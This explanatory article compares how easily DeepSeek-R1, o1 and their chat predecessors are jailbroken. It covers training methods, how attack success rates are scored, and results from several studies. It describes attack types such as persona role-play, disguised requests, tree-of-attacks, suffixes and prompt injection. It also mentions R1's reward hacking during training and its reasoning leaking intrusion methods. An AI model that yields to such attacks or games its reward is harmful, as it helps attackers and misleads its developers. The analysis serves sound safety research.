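# Jailbreak robustness of reasoning models compared with their predecessors

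## The models, the attacks and the question about personas

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a language model to provide something its developers trained it to refuse, such as weapon instructions or working malware. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that writes out a long stretch of reasoning before it answers, and DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. Researchers have tested whether such reasoning models are easier or harder to jailbreak than earlier chat models, with conflicting results. R1 looks far easier to jailbreak than DeepSeek's chat model V3 in some tests and slightly harder in others.

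One likely reason is that a reasoning model differs from a chat model in several ways at once. Its developer has usually changed the reward, the example answers and the safety training, and the model also reasons before it answers. Telling these changes apart takes some knowledge of how developers make the models.

### From base model to reasoning model

All of these models start as a *base model*, which a developer trains only to predict text. A base model is more likely to continue a question than to answer it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model from Meta, the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives his dates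 in office and stops.

That further training turns a base model into a *chat model*, which answers as an assistant without a long reasoning phase. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o are chat models. The training usually has two parts. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. It still trains by predicting the next word, but only on dialogues of the desired form. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For a chat model, the score mostly comes from a reward model, a second network trained on comparisons between answers to predict which ones people prefer. Either part can teach the model to refuse, SFT by including refusals among the examples and RL by giving them high scores.

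A *reasoning model* writes a long *chain of thought* before its final answer. Users of R1 can read it. According to *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI hides o1's raw chain of thought, partly to keep it useful for monitoring, and shows users a summary.

The main new ingredient in these models is *outcome-based RL*, which rewards only the checked result, such as a sum that matches the known answer or code that passes its tests. Lambert calls it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), sets out the procedure. For each question the model writes 16 attempts, and a program gives each attempt a reward $r$ of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each attempt then receives an "advantage":

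$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable.

This reward does not measure harm, tone or character, so any effect of outcome-based RL on a model's refusals is a side effect. The side effects could be large because the procedure lets the model move far from its starting point. RL on language models normally penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, but DeepSeek gave that penalty a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the newest version of the model every 400 steps.

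### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, R1 and V3

DeepSeek published its training methods in unusual detail and released its models' weights publicly, which makes them the best available models for separating the causes of differences in jailbreak robustness. R1-Zero, R1 and V3 all start from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base.

R1-Zero is the simplest case. DeepSeek trained it from V3-Base using outcome-based RL, with no SFT and so no example answers to imitate. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. The reward gave equal weight to correct answers and to the use of tags to mark off the reasoning, and it had no safety component. The model's score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

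R1-Zero still has something of an assistant in it. The template around every training question describes a conversation between a user and an assistant who thinks before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* also acknowledges that some web pages in V3-Base's training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. So V3-Base had probably trained on a good deal of assistant-style text, perhaps including refusals, before RL began.

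R1-Zero was hard to read. It mixed Chinese with English, and it reasoned as "we" or with no pronoun. To get a more usable model, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages:

1. **A small SFT set.** DeepSeek collected thousands of R1-Zero's solutions, kept those with correct answers, and had human annotators and a language model rewrite them in a conversational first person. It fine-tuned V3-Base on the result.
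2. **Outcome-based RL.** The reward was again for correct answers, with an extra term for keeping the chain of thought in one language.
3. **A large SFT set.** DeepSeek sampled solutions from the stage 2 model and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, including creative writing, factual questions and role-play, some of them from V3's own SFT data.
4. **A final RL stage.** This ran for 1,700 steps, mostly on reasoning problems. Only in the last 400 steps did DeepSeek add general prompts and reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The harmlessness model had learned from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and it scored the chain of thought as well as the answer.

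DeepSeek kept the last part short because longer training against the reward models led to reward hacking, in which the helpfulness score kept rising while the model got worse at programming problems.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out that the large SFT run in stage 3 starts again from V3-Base. DeepSeek discarded the weights trained with RL in stage 2 and kept only the text they produced. The released R1 therefore learned most of its reasoning by imitation, and its own RL lasted 1,700 steps, against 10,400 for R1-Zero. That makes R1 a rather poor example of outcome-based RL, though people often treat it as the standard one. The harmlessness reward came at the end, so no later stage of pure correctness reward could weaken its effect. If R1's refusals are weak, a likelier explanation is that 400 steps gave it too little safety training.

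DeepSeek trained both V3 and R1 from V3-Base, rather than training R1 from V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek made V3 by fine-tuning V3-Base on 1.5 million examples and then applying RL, with rule-based checks where an answer was checkable and a reward model elsewhere. V3 therefore received some outcome-based reward on mathematics and code. It also learned some of R1's reasoning, because DeepSeek used an internal R1 model to help produce V3's reasoning examples. Data went the other way too, from V3 to R1. V3's SFT data and RL prompts include role-play, so both models have been trained to speak as someone else.

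| Model | Starts from | Imitation (SFT) | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | None | 10,400 steps for correctness and format |
| R1 | V3-Base | About 800,000 examples | 1,700 steps for correctness, with helpfulness and harmlessness in the last 400 |
| V3 | V3-Base | 1.5 million examples | Checked correctness plus a reward model |
| Distilled R1 models | Qwen or Llama models | The same 800,000 examples as R1 | None |

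The last row covers *distilled models*, the smaller and cheaper models that many safety tests use. A distilled model learns by SFT to imitate a reasoning model's outputs. DeepSeek made six, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, and according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), it ran no RL on them directly. It trained them on the examples from R1's stage 3, which it collected before introducing the harmlessness reward. So neither the distilled models nor the model whose text they imitated had been trained with that reward. A high jailbreak rate in a distilled model is therefore evidence about imitation, and only weak evidence about outcome-based RL.

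The six also started from different kinds of model. DeepSeek built the 70-billion-parameter one on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model that already refused harmful requests, so the imitation could overwrite those refusals. It built the other five on models without that chat training, so comparing one of them with the official chat model of the same size again compares siblings rather than a model with its predecessor.

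### What is public about o1 and GPT-4o

OpenAI has disclosed much less. The o1 system card, a safety report that OpenAI (2024) published with the model, states that large-scale RL taught o1 to reason and lists broad categories of pre-training data, but it names no base model. It uses GPT-4o as a baseline but does not say that o1 descends from it. Another version of the card adds that the base model stayed the same between a near-final checkpoint and the later releases, but does not identify that model.

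In *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, AI Futures compares the models' knowledge cutoffs and prices and guesses that o1 is GPT-4o with reasoning training added. The guess is plausible, but it would not settle how the two models are related, because AI Futures uses "base model" loosely, for models that already have some chat training. OpenAI may have trained o1 from the finished GPT-4o chat assistant or from the raw text predictor underneath it, in which case the two models share a base, as R1 and V3 do. GPT-4o can therefore safely be called o1's predecessor only in the sense that it came out first.

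o1 had safety training beyond outcome-based RL. OpenAI reports that o1 inherited the refusal training and moderation models of earlier systems, and OpenAI also taught it to reason about the company's written safety rules. Comparing o1 with GPT-4o therefore doesn't separate the effects of these safety measures from the effect of rewarding correct answers.

### Jailbreaks and how testers count them

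Jailbreaks fall into a few broad types. Some give the model a character to play or present the request as fiction. Others disguise the request, for example by encoding it or breaking it into harmless-looking pieces. An attacker may also work up to the request over many turns, or use a program to search for odd strings of text that stop the model from refusing. With reasoning models, an attacker can also try to steer the chain of thought.

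The usual measure is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attempts that a judge counts as having produced the forbidden help. Suppose a tester puts each of 50 harmful requests into 4 different attack prompts, for a total of 200 attempts. If the judge counts 60 successes, the ASR is 60/200, or 30%. But if those successes are spread over 35 of the 50 requests, a tester who counts a request as broken once any of the four attacks works will report 35/50, or 70%, for the same model. A stricter judge might reject 20 of the 60 successes because the answers contain no usable help, which would lower the first figure to 20%.

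Published tests differ in how they score attacks and judge answers. StrongREJECT, one of the benchmarks OpenAI uses, scores a model only against the most effective 10% of attack techniques for each prompt. With 20 techniques, only the two most effective count, and an average over all 20 would give the model a much better score. The judge is usually another language model. DeepSeek had GPT-4o sort answers into unsafe, safe and rejected, and found that it agreed with human raters on more than 95% of a sample. This agreement on plain questions may not carry over to jailbreaks, where the answer can be written in code or inside a story.

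An *external filter* is a separate system that blocks or withdraws a model's answers. In DeepSeek's online service, a keyword list flags suspicious conversations, V3 reviews them against written standards, and the service can retract the answer. R1's downloadable weights come without this filter, so tests of the online service and of the downloaded weights can give different rates for the same model. For closed models such as o1, an outside tester generally sees only the combined effect of the model's refusals and the company's filters.

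A baseline for direct requests, with no attack, is also useful. If a model already answers 40% of harmful requests when a user simply asks, an ASR of 45% means the attack did very little.

### One assistant among many voices

ASR matters because it bears on how much harm people can do with a model. It may also be a clue to the model's *persona*. A persona is a character, with its own dispositions, that the model's output expresses. A base model can express many personas because it has learned from text by many people. For example, it can continue a doctor's letter or a villain's monologue in the matching voice.

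*Persona selection model*, by Claude developer Anthropic, describes the assistant as one of these characters. In this account, the assistant is pure role-play before further training, like the doctor or the villain, and later training adjusts how that character responds. Anthropic compares the model to an actor or author with a vast repertoire, but offers this only as a useful mental model. Anthropic's *Assistant axis* gives the picture some support from inside the networks. It reports that base models already contain an internal direction that tracks how assistant-like the current character is, and that in these models the direction is associated with human types such as therapists and consultants, which suggests that the assistant grows out of existing characters.

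*Are we aligning the model or just its mask*, an essay on Anthropic's idea, describes the result of training as a distribution over possible assistants, where the conversation so far and the operator's instructions affect which one appears. A determined user may still be able to reach other characters besides these assistants. A model's *persona range* is the set of personas that prompting can get it to express and sustain. "Sustain" matters because a model can talk like a pirate while keeping the assistant's judgement about what to refuse, in which case little has changed except its way of speaking.

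Outcome-based RL could plausibly push this range in either direction.

The *narrowing hypothesis* is that reasoning training consolidates the assistant persona. Successful attempts at hard mathematics problems tend to be patient, methodical and careful to check their work, while attempts in most other voices tend to fail. Thousands of training steps therefore make the methodical voice more likely and the others less likely. R1-Zero's template also labels the problem-solver as the assistant. If the effect carries over from mathematics to ordinary conversation, which is very uncertain, a prompt meant to install another character has a stronger default to overcome. ASR should then fall, especially for attacks that work by giving the model a persona.

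The *widening hypothesis* is that outcome-based RL weakens the refusals and habits from earlier training that keep the model in the assistant persona. The reward for correct answers does nothing to maintain them as the weights change. It may even slightly discourage refusals, since a refusal never earns a point on a mathematics problem, though models seldom refuse those anyway. If this hypothesis is right, ASR should rise, again most of all for persona attacks, and the model should stay in other characters for longer.

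The two hypotheses are easiest to test from different starting points. Outcome-based RL can only loosen what earlier training put in place, so the natural test of loosening is to compare a chat model before and after that RL. R1-Zero started from a base model with no refusal training, so if it complies with harmful requests, that may only mean nobody taught it to refuse.

The third possibility is that ASR changes while the persona range stays where it was. A simple decomposition shows how. Treat each answer to an attack as coming from one persona $k$:

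$$P(\text{help} \mid \text{attack}) = \sum_k P(k \mid \text{attack}) \; P(\text{help} \mid k, \text{attack})$$

A rise in the attack success rate (ASR) alone doesn't show whether a model has become easier to push out of its assistant persona or whether the assistant itself refuses less. Suppose that under some attack a model stays in its assistant persona 80% of the time and slips into another character 20% of the time, and that the assistant gives the forbidden help in 10% of cases and the other character in 50%. The ASR is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%. If further training makes the model slip more often, so that the split becomes 60 to 40, the ASR rises to 26%. It also rises to 26% if the split stays at 80 to 20 but the assistant helps in 20% of cases.

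This is a simplification, because a model can blend characters and the split under one attack is only a sample of what prompting can reach, but it suggests what to look for. If only the assistant's own willingness has changed, ASR should shift about as much for direct and disguised requests as for persona attacks, and harmless role-play should look the same as before. If the range of personas has changed, ASR should shift more for persona attacks than for other requests, and harmless role-play should change too. Persona range and ASR can also diverge completely. For example, a model may play a convincing villain for fifty turns without ever giving instructions that work, in which case its persona range is wide and its ASR is low.

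## DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3

R1 and V3 share a base model, so comparing them is a natural way to look for an effect of reasoning training on jailbreak robustness. At least five studies have tried jailbreaks on both. DeepSeek's own study found R1 much less robust than V3, one outside study found it slightly less robust, and three found it somewhat more robust. Much of the disagreement comes from V3, whose results vary far more across studies than R1's.

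### DeepSeek's own test

The largest gap is in the safety report at the end of *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek sorted unsafe content into 28 kinds, including cybercrime, self-harm, religious discrimination and academic cheating. For each kind it wrote 20 questions in Chinese and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. It also put together 2,232 jailbreak templates, instructions that can go with any question, and combined them with the questions at random.

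GPT-4o then sorted the answers into three classes. A "safe" answer engages with the question and warns about the risk. A "rejected" answer is a plain refusal, from either the model or the external filter. An "unsafe" answer breaks the safety standards.

| | Unsafe, plain question | Unsafe, with jailbreak | Rejected, plain question | Rejected, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 8.9% |
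| R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 25.4% | 46.5% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 27.3% | 87.3% |

Without jailbreaks, the unfiltered models have fairly similar unsafe rates. R1's extra unsafe answers come mostly from questions about crime (28.9% unsafe, against 17.3% for V3) and harm to people (32.5% against 17.5%), while the two models' rates on discrimination are about the same. Jailbreaks double V3's unsafe rate and more than triple R1's. Under attack, 54.7% of V3's answers are safe, compared with 12.2% of R1's, calculated by subtracting the unsafe and rejected answers from 100%.

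R1's slightly higher starting point can't explain why its rate rose 60.7 points while V3's rose 18.8. Something in these templates works on R1 and mostly fails on V3, but the published figures don't show what, because DeepSeek pooled all the templates. Separate rates for templates that assign the model a character and templates that disguise the request would have helped show whether R1 has a wider range of personas than V3 or its assistant persona refuses less.

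DeepSeek also changed GPT-4o's judging instructions for the jailbreak test, telling it to look harder for signs of manipulation. Some of the rise in unsafe ratings under attack may therefore come from stricter judging. The change applied to both models, so it probably doesn't affect which one does worse.

The bottom two rows show the filter's effect. It removes about 94% of V3's unsafe answers and 95% of R1's under attack, but only 70% and 66% on plain questions. The filtered services therefore give fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain questions. A likely reason is that ready-made jailbreaks are easy to spot. The filter uses V3 as a reviewer, and the first of its written standards is to watch for jailbreaking, role-play and leading questions. An attacker who designed prompts to avoid the keyword list might get more unsafe answers than DeepSeek's templates did.

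Both models look robust through the online service, but their downloaded weights are almost 50 points apart. DeepSeek blurs the difference between the service and the weights when it states that R1 "performs exceptionally well" on questions about illegal behaviour, which fits the filtered rate of 6.6% but hardly the unfiltered 28.9%.

DeepSeek also translated the plain questions into 50 languages, making 9,330 questions in all. It gave 5 points for a safe answer, 4 for a rejection and 0 for an unsafe answer. Without the filter, V3 earned 75.3% of the possible points and R1 74.2%. Applying the same scoring to the Chinese and English results above gives V3 about 81% and R1 about 74%. V3's lead on plain questions nearly disappears across the wider set of languages because its score drops while R1's stays about the same.

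### Four outside tests

In outside tests, jailbreaks usually succeed against V3 as well. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 810 adversarial prompts from WildGuard, a public dataset for testing moderation tools, with GPT-4o as the judge. The ASR was 84.57% for V3 and 73.93% for R1. With that many prompts, a gap of more than 10 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the dataset mixes harmful and harmless adversarial prompts, and the paper gives only one rate per model for the whole set.

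Zhou and colleagues saw cases where R1 identified the danger in its chain of thought and then gave a relatively safe answer. They also describe three ways this fails. In its chain of thought, R1 may identify the danger but carry on with the request anyway, accept the attacker's cover story, or never mention safety.

In a second study, R1 was again less safe than V3 on plain requests, this time by a much larger margin, but more robust to jailbreaks. For *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,100 test cases in Chinese and English, based on a Chinese standard for generative AI services. GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct served as judges. On plain requests, R1's ASR averaged about 42% and V3's about 11%. The researchers then combined the requests with common jailbreak methods and had people evaluate both models' answers.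 V3's ASR rose to 95–100% in many categories, while R1's was typically 80–90% in Chinese and 85–95% in English.

Ying and colleagues attribute R1's weakness on plain requests to its exposed chain of thought, though they did not test R1 with the reasoning hidden. In their tests, the gap between the models is about 49 points in English and only 13 in Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that R1 often writes no chain of thought when it answers Chinese questions about cultural values. If R1 also skips it for harmful requests in Chinese, the smaller gap there would fit Ying and colleagues' explanation, but neither study checked this.

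*Thoughtology* has its own comparison of the two models, on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard public collection of harmful requests. The judge was Llama-Guard, a safety classifier. Asked directly, V3 gave harmful answers to 18% of the requests and R1 to 30%, or 36 and 60 requests. The published percentages by category are precise enough to recover the counts:

| Category | Requests | V3 harmful | R1 harmful |
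|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | 28 | 1 | 13 |
| Cybercrime | 40 | 14 | 17 |
| Misinformation | 34 | 17 | 20 |
| Illegal activity | 58 | 2 | 7 |
| Harassment | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| General harm | 21 | 1 | 2 |

Half of R1's 24 extra harmful answers are in the chemical and biological category. In the other categories, the two models differ by only a few requests. V3 seems to have learned to refuse questions about dangerous substances, which R1 learned less well or not at all. A general change in the model's behavior would more likely show up in all categories.

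R1 wrote the attacks for the jailbreak test, using four known jailbreaks as examples. For instance, it recast a request for a poison recipe as research for a thriller. These attacks worked on V3 66% of the time and on R1 72.5% of the time. With 200 requests, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. On Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, plain requests worked 0.5% of the time and the same attacks worked 73% of the time, so refusing nearly all plain requests did not make it resistant to jailbreaks.

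The fifth study, *Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025), used garak, an automated toolkit for testing the security of language models. The ASR, averaged over 35 kinds of attack, was 39.14% for V3 and 34.94% for R1.

| Study | Judge | V3, plain | R1, plain | V3, attacked | R1, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1*, no filter | GPT-4o | 17.6% | 25.2% | 36.4% | 85.9% |
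| *Thoughtology* | Llama-Guard | 18.0% | 30.0% | 66.0% | 72.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-4o | 61.2% | 48.4% | 84.6% | 73.9% |
| Ying and colleagues | Two models and people | about 11% | about 42% | often 95–100% | typically 80–95% |
| Krishna and colleagues | garak | – | – | 39.1% | 34.9% |

The plain figures for Zhou and colleagues come from a different set of questions, AIR-Bench, which has 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies.

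Krishna and colleagues' figures average over very different kinds of attack, so they are hard to compare with the rest. In the other four studies, attack success rates range from roughly 70% to 95% for R1 and from 36% to nearly 100% for V3. All four therefore show that R1 without a filter is easy to jailbreak, but they differ on whether V3 is any harder.

### Why the tests disagree

The gap between R1 and V3 probably differs between the two tests partly because the attacks differ in strength. A weak attack gets past only the less robust model, which produces a large gap, while a strong one gets past both. DeepSeek combined templates and questions at random, which must have produced some odd pairings, and V3 withstood most of the resulting prompts. In *Thoughtology*, R1 rewrote each request individually, and V3 failed two-thirds of the time. DeepSeek may also have trained V3 to refuse prompts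 resembling its own templates, which would make V3 look better in DeepSeek's test than in others, though there is no public evidence either way.

Attack strength can explain why the gap shrinks, but not why it reverses. For R1 to do better than V3 on WildGuard, it has to resist some prompts that V3 doesn't. This might be because R1's chain of thought sometimes exposes the trick, or because of the harmlessness reward in its last 400 training steps. Comparing R1 with V3 alone can't separate these two explanations.

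Language is a poor explanation for the different results. Ying and colleagues found that R1 compares worst with V3 in English. Half of DeepSeek's questions were in Chinese, so if language explained the difference, DeepSeek should have found a smaller gap between the models than the English tests did.

Another large influence is whether the judge reads R1's chain of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* allows this to be worked out for HarmBench, because DeepSeek scored R1 both with its reasoning hidden and with it shown. The scores are safety scores, so higher is better:

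| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 67.0 | 96.0 |
| R1, reasoning hidden | 58.0 | 96.3 |
| R1, reasoning shown | 35.0 | 89.3 |

Without the filter, V3's unsafe rate is 100 − 67 = 33%. R1's is 42% if the judge sees only the final answer and 65% if it also sees the reasoning. The total gap between R1 and V3 splits like this:

$$65 - 33 = (42 - 33) + (65 - 42) = 9 + 23$$

R1's final answers account for 9 points of the 32-point gap between R1 and V3. The other 23 come from R1's chain of thought, for which V3 has no counterpart. With the filter on and the reasoning hidden, R1 scores 0.3 points better than V3. The same model, questions and judge can therefore support the claim that R1 is far less safe than V3, a little less safe, or about as safe, depending on whether the reasoning is counted and the filter is on.

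The headline jailbreak result of 85.9% may also include cases where R1's reasoning was unsafe but its answer was not. In the HarmBench table, DeepSeek uses the plain label "DeepSeek R1" for the version with reasoning shown. The label may mean the same thing in the jailbreak table, which has only one unfiltered row for R1 and no mention of hidden reasoning. It is hard to say how many such cases the 85.9% would include, but on HarmBench they made up most of the gap.

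Zhou and colleagues found a similar difference when they scored R1's reasoning and answers separately on WildGuard. The chains of thought contained unsafe content 81.1% of the time, against 66.8% for the answers. They report 73.93% elsewhere for the same dataset and don't explain the discrepancy. Counting the reasoning would erase most of R1's advantage over V3, whose rate was 84.57%.

R1's reasoning can sometimes reveal harmful information even when R1 refuses the request. In one example, R1 went through ways to break into the United Nations' networks and then declined to help. In milder cases, R1 planned how to steer the user towards something legitimate and mentioned some general information along the way. A judge who marks both kinds of reasoning as unsafe treats fairly sensible deliberation the same as a leak.

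A test of misuse risk should count R1's chain of thought as well as its final answer, because anyone who runs the weights can read both. If the test is instead about which persona the model ends up expressing, a chain of thought that considers a harmful request and then refuses it looks more like an assistant's reasoning than a different character's.

DeepSeek attributes R1's poor HarmBench score largely to intellectual property, because R1 writes out song lyrics on request and the benchmark counts that as unsafe. *Thoughtology* found a 12-point gap on plain requests even though its six categories don't include copyright, so lyrics clearly don't fully explain R1's greater willingness to comply there. On the five other safety benchmarks that DeepSeek reports, R1 and V3 are within about three points of each other.

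Judges differ in how much help they require before they count an attack as successful. Krishna and colleagues counted only full compliance as success. On most of their tests with plain requests, Zhou and colleagues counted an answer as safe only if it contained nothing that helped the user. If a model declined to plan a cyberattack but mentioned two useful techniques, its answer would be unsafe under Zhou and colleagues' rule, but Krishna and colleagues would count the attack as a failure. Zhou and colleagues' rule probably leads to more unsafe ratings for reasoning models, which tend to write longer and more detailed answers that are more likely to include something useful.

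The choice of judging model also matters. HarmBench's official judge is based on LLaMA-2-13B, a fairly small model from 2023, and DeepSeek replaced it with GPT-4o after finding its verdicts unreliable. But the judging model can't be the main reason for the conflicting jailbreak results, since both DeepSeek and Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and got opposite rankings. They may have given it quite different instructions.

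### How the average decides the winner

Krishna and colleagues' result depends on how much weight each kind of attack gets. They ran 35 "probes", or attack types, in seven categories, and sampled each probe three times. The categories are very uneven in size:

| Category | Probes | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal control codes | 2 | 59.2% | 55.2% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 17 | 26.0% | 26.2% |
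| Malware requests | 4 | 89.5% | 64.2% |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 52.0% | 52.6% |
| Adversarial suffix | 1 | 0.0% | 47.4% |
| Tree of attacks | 1 | 3.7% | 81.5% |
| Cross-site scripting | 4 | 37.2% | 0.0% |

Terminal control codes are hidden characters that can take over a command-line window if the model prints them. Prompt injection is text meant to override the model's existing instructions. An adversarial suffix is a string added to the end of a request to stop the model from refusing. Cross-site scripting means getting the model to output code that runs in someone's web browser and can steal data. The tree of attacks (TAP) is an automated method that generates many versions of a jailbreak, drops the unpromising ones and develops the rest.

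Weighting each category by its number of probes gives 39.5% for V3 and 35.9% for R1, close to the published averages. Role-play, where the models are level, then makes up almost half of the total, and the two categories where R1 does terribly count for one thirty-fifth each. If every category counts equally, the ranking reverses:

$$\text{V3: } \frac{59.2+26.0+89.5+52.0+0.0+3.7+37.2}{7} = \frac{267.6}{7} \approx 38.2\%$$

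$$\text{R1: } \frac{55.2+26.2+64.2+52.6+47.4+81.5+0.0}{7} = \frac{327.1}{7} \approx 46.7\%$$

R1 goes from about 4 points better than V3 to about 8 points worse, with no change in the data.

Neither weighting is obviously right. Weighting by number of probes favors attacks for which garak happens to include more variants, while equal weights let a single probe count as much as seventeen. R1's overall advantage also depends on the four cross-site scripting probes. Without them, the probe-weighted figures are 39.8% for V3 and 40.6% for R1. These probes have little to do with jailbreaks in the usual sense. Refusing to output risky web code is useful, but it is weak evidence of how firmly a model holds to its refusals when someone tries to talk it out of them.

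The tree of attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time on V3 and 81.5% of the time on R1, a more striking result than any average. These rates match 1 and 22 successes out of 27 outputs, which is a small sample, but the difference is far too large to be chance. In DeepSeek's own test, too, most attempts failed on V3 and succeeded on R1. Together with the suffix result, this is the best evidence from outside DeepSeek that some attacks work much better on R1.

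Not every reasoning model shares this weakness. Krishna and colleagues also found that the tree of attacks succeeded less often on Llama-3.3-Nemotron, a reasoning model from NVIDIA, than on Meta's chat model Llama 3.3 (25.9% vs. 48.1%). But it succeeded more often on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen series, than on a Qwen chat model built for coding (81.5% vs. 40.7%).

### The distilled pair

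Zhou and colleagues also compared Llama 3.3 with R1-70B, the distilled model that DeepSeek made from it. R1-70B began as the finished Llama chat model, so any difference between the two comes from DeepSeek's fine-tuning, which makes this comparison cleaner in one respect than R1 against V3. The table gives unsafe rates or attack success rates for both pairs, so lower is better.

| Test | Llama 3.3 | R1-70B | V3 | R1 |
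|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench, policy violations | 47.1% | 54.0% | 61.2% | 48.4% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 72.9% | 77.7% | 85.4% | 92.6% |
| Malicious code execution | 29.6% | 56.8% | 17.8% | 50.4% |
| Phishing conversations | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt injection | 25.1% | 39.0% | 34.3% | 40.2% |
| WildGuard jailbreaks | 82.1% | 74.6% | 84.6% | 73.9% |

R1-70B is worse than Llama 3.3 on all four tests with plain harmful requests, and much worse when the task is to run malicious code. It is 7.5 points better on jailbreaks, so Zhou and colleagues' own results contradict their conclusion that distillation made the model less safe in all of their safety tests.

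R1 differs from V3 in much the same way that R1-70B differs from its predecessor, except on AIR-Bench, where R1 is safer than V3. R1 is 33 points worse than V3 on malicious code and 11 points better on WildGuard's jailbreak prompts. R1-70B had no outcome-based RL and no harmlessness reward of its own, so neither is needed to make a model weaker on malicious code or somewhat stronger against WildGuard's prompts.

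The simplest explanation for the weaker refusals is the fine-tuning data, which consisted mostly of solved problems. Training a model on hundreds of thousands of helpful answers can weaken its refusals even if none of the answers is harmful. Zhou and colleagues suggest the same explanation for R1-70B, citing earlier work on fine-tuning. Reasoning before answering might explain the jailbreaks, since R1 and R1-70B both do it. But they also learned from the same examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

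Outcome-based RL may still be responsible for R1's other weaknesses. R1 looks much worse than V3 under DeepSeek's templates and the tree of attacks, but Zhou and colleagues did not run either on the distilled pair. Their results do show that a difference between R1 and V3 isn't by itself evidence about RL, since imitation alone can produce differences of the same kind and roughly the same size.

### When an attack succeeds

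ASR counts every successful attack equally, but some answers help an attacker far more than others. Zhou and colleagues examined this difference in two ways.

One comparison on AIR-Bench used only the questions that both models in a pair had answered unsafely, because otherwise a model could score higher just by failing on different questions. Two reward models rated how helpful the answers were. R1's answers scored higher than V3's, and R1-70B's higher than Llama 3.3's.

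In the phishing test, the model under test tries to trick a simulated victim into giving up information or running malware. V3 and R1 both attempted the deception in all 200 conversations, so their ASRs are identical. Llama 3.3 then graded their technique on a scale from 0 to 5. R1 averaged 2.89 and V3 averaged 2.17. The biggest difference was in persuasion, where R1 scored 3.78 and V3 scored 2.58.

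These measurements are indirect. Reward models are trained on what people like in an answer, including clear structure and detail, and their scores don't measure whether harmful instructions would work. The phishing victim was also a language model. But the results point in the direction one would expect from a more capable model, and they make R1's lower ASR on WildGuard less reassuring. A model that is jailbroken 74% of the time could easily be more dangerous than one jailbroken 85% of the time if its harmful answers are better.

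R1 writes better phishing messages than V3, but both models complied every time they were asked to write them. This is a reason to consider capability separately from character in the question about personas.

### Government tests and later models

US government tests of DeepSeek's models found some of the highest jailbreak rates reported, but they don't compare R1 with the original V3. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published results for R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1, a successor to V3. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models tested. CAISI describes R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model, which suggests that it was no worse than V3.1, although the ranking means little at rates this high.

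The gap between 94% and 8% probably reflects differences in safeguards as well as in the models themselves. According to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the tests used locally run weights, so they bypassed DeepSeek's filter. But two of the American models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, are closed, and outsiders can normally reach them only through a company's service. In a later round of tests, CAISI ran Chinese open-weight models on its own servers and left the system-level safeguards of closed US models switched on (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026).

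If the 2025 tests worked the same way, they compared an unfiltered model with services that may have had filters. Filters can greatly affect the results. By DeepSeek's own figures, its filter cut R1's unsafe rate under attack from 85.9% to 4.3%. But filters probably don't explain the whole difference, because one of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is also open-weight. The unfiltered rate is still the relevant one for comparing the risks of downloaded models.

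The 2026 assessment also scores attacks differently from DeepSeek. For malicious cyber requests, CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and reported the most effective one, whereas DeepSeek averaged over its whole collection. As with StrongREJECT, reporting the best jailbreak makes a model look worse than an average would, but it is closer to what a determined attacker would experience. CAISI also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained. The best jailbreak tended to reduce that detail for GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, so counting compliance alone would have overstated what the attacker gained.

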